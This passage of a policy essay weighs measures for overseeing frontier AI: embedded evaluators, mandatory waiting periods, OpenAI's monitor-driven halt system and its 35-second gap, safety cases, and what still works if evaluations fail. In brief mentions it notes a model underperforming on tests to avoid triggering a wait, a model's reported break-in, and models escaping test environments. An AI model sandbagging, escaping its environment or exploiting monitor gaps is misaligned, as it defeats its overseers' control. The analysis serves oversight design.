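METR had no blocking power when it found fault with Anthropic's risk reports, so it could only publish its opinion. Lifland supports creating such a power, although he expects bitter disputes because the science of risk assessment is immature. He thinks leaving the decision to the companies would be worse.

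Embedding evaluators in the company addresses the lack of access. Someone who works there for months can follow how a model was trained and notice records that nobody mentioned, whereas a reviewer with ten days and a questionnaire sees what the company chooses to send. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations, who should help catch each other's mistakes, but they will all miss a danger if they trust the same misleading test.

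Some opponents think this package is already too restrictive. Fortune (2026) quotes David Sacks's warning that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American offices that issue driving licences) and that models would queue for approval while China went ahead. He was responding to Amodei's earlier calls for regulation, but the objection applies to mandatory testing in general. A long enough queue would restrict developers about as much as a pause, and the package would lose its main advantage under the necessity test. A legal deadline for each review could prevent this, provided the government also decided what should happen if the evaluators were still unsure at the deadline.

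### Waiting periods

The wait in Amodei's plan is a small pause. For a fixed time, a new model can't be used to help build its successor, which gives evaluators longer to find a fault before that use begins. Anthropic's experimental 14-day version exempts safety and security work.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes how a regulator could enforce such a wait. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact version of a model, and could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems take longer to appear, such as those that arise in long tasks or in large groups of AI agents. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one version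 early, for instance to stop another model that was already doing damage.

Filing a hash proves when a model existed, but somebody still has to check what the company's staff used it for. Embedded evaluators are well suited to do this, so the two measures strengthen each other, much like the parts of Brazil's tyre policy.

How much a wait helps depends on how quickly testers find faults. Suppose they have the same chance each day of finding a fault they haven't yet found, and take 30 days on average. They would find a given fault within 14 days 37% of the time, within 60 days 86% of the time, and within 90 days 95% of the time. If 20% of faults are undetectable by their methods, these figures fall to 30%, 69% and 76%, and can't exceed 80% however long the wait.

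Real faults can take much longer to find. Anthropic discovered its model's January 2026 break-in only after its first review in July. Nobody had been looking for such incidents, so the delay was due to neglect as well as difficulty. But a 14-day wait would have helped only if someone had spent it reading the right transcripts.

A wait also slows AI research, since researchers have to use older models. This effect seems modest. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

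*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same research group's model, so an error in it would affect both. The small effect is plausible in any case, because research continues during the wait with the best model that has already completed its waiting period, and that model is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

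Häggström supposes, as an illustration, that there are six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of ability. As a rough upper limit, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six waits of 60 days would add 360, assuming all research stopped during every wait. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, so he would need either much longer waits or other measures as well.

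Westover proposes a six-month lag for any new model as a stopgap. He also suggests banning AI research with models made after January 2026. The lag would give testers much more time than Amodei's wait, and it depends only on a model's date, so nobody has to measure the model's capabilities. Amodei's wait applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a model that performs below its ability might never trigger it.

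A six-month lag also has larger drawbacks. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. The lag would use up some of that lead, though less than six months of it, because research would continue with older models. It would also apply to harmless models. It is still much less restrictive than a full pause, since companies could keep training and selling models.

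The length of a partial pause is a poor guide to its effect. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay may still be worthwhile, because six weeks of security work is useful regardless of its effect on the timetable.

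Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse, according to Parekh. The halt should protect the public from misuse by customers, but it doesn't address a model that causes harm inside the company or during a test.

### OpenAI's halt system and safety cases

OpenAI has focused on the gap between noticing a problem and stopping it. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an earlier case in which an alert did not lead to the expected stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's 35-second halt system, which tracks the jobs its research models are running, including training, testing and data processing.

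凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) describes how monitoring models can stop a training job. They read the reasoning and actions of the model in training. When they find something worrying, they alert staff or stop the job directly, depending on the risk. To stop a job, they send its number to the control system. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The refusal can come up to 35 seconds late because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions.

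If the control system breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system is working again. A regulator that refuses licences by default follows the same principle. But the software's default applies only when the control system isn't working, so a dangerous job continues if the monitors check it and detect nothing wrong.

In the earlier example, the government acted on 95% of the dangers auditors found. A perfect halt system would raise this to 100%, and audits would then prevent the harm 76% of the time instead of 72%. The benefit would be much larger in an industry that had been ignoring its auditors. A halt system also limits the damage when a fault appears during training, long before auditors report. A regulator would still need the legal right to order its use.

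OpenAI has also begun to require more argument before work goes ahead. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these to become full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI is harder to assess rigorously than aviation or nuclear power. Unlike an audit before release, this requirement lets a reviewer object while the model is still in training. If Westover's objection to safety cases is right, though, the reviewer would have to be willing to stop a very expensive run over an unconvincing document.

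OpenAI no longer relies on isolated test environments alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools, and most other uses. A model that gets out of its test environment may therefore still set off a monitor. The two safeguards work in different ways, so they are less likely to fail together than two similar tests.

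### Who decides, and whether it is enough

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such measures are enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that Amodei has to believe that excellent operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, leaving aside the economic and social effects, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also thinks that by racing to the front so that rivals will copy its safety practices, Anthropic encourages them to race too.

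Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but says a leading company has more influence on how others behave. This disagreement is partly about whether Anthropic should be racing at all. A law would bind every American frontier company, so it wouldn't depend on the others imitating a responsible leader. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's view that federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Stricter state laws could address something the federal government missed. Lawsuits can encourage companies to be careful, but they compensate people only after the harm, so they help little against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

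The AI Futures Project would go further than any of these packages. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. He sees a partial pause as useful mainly because it gives people some more time. He aims to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, and a delay of a few months could not provide that level of protection.

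In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is more concerned about who is in charge. Responding to Amodei's first essay, he argued that the proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the industry should not design its own regulation. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires it, and that monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy penalties.

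Karpf also thinks pay will compromise evaluators' independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that an evaluator whom the industry pays equally well won't be independent. He expects something like the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge fraud, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

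In his second essay, Amodei partly answers this criticism by calling for a law that would require companies to admit evaluators and let the government block a model. Anthropic could then no longer withdraw access at will. The law would not solve the problem of evaluators' pay. A levy on AI companies could fund competitive salaries without letting any company choose its own evaluator, and the experiment in Gujarat suggests that this kind of change can make auditors much more honest.

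Even bank supervisors sometimes fail to use their powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as for similar banks. Its supervisors had access to the bank and legal authority over it, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems.

### If the evaluations are wrong

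A government can test any package by assuming that its evaluators have missed the danger, and then asking which parts would still protect people.

| Measure | If evaluators miss the danger |
|---|---|
| Power to block a model | The government has no reason to use it |
| Embedded evaluators | They may find other evidence, unless they rely on the same tests |
| Wait for significantly more capable models | It may never start, if tests also underestimate the model |
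| Six-month lag for every new model | It still applies |
| Fast halt system | It helps only if a monitor or a person notices bad behaviour |
| Safety case | A reviewer may still reject it for other gaps |
| Cap on computing power for research | It still applies |

The evaluation in the earlier example has a 20% chance of having a hidden flaw. It catches 90% of dangerous systems when it works properly and 20% when it has the flaw. With a perfect halt system, audits that use this evaluation prevent the harm 76% of the time. Improving the evaluation until it caught every dangerous system when it worked properly would raise this only to 84%, because the chance of a hidden flaw would remain.

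Suppose the government instead keeps the imperfect evaluation and adds a six-month lag that prevents half of the remaining disasters, whether or not the evaluation is flawed. The package works 95% of the time without the flaw and 60% with it, or 88% on average. That is better than a pause with an 80% chance of holding, so the pause would be unnecessary if the government wanted the best average.

But half is a generous assumption, because a delay prevents a disaster only if people use the time well. If the lag prevented one in ten of the remaining disasters, the package would work 78% of the time, and the pause would be slightly more reliable.
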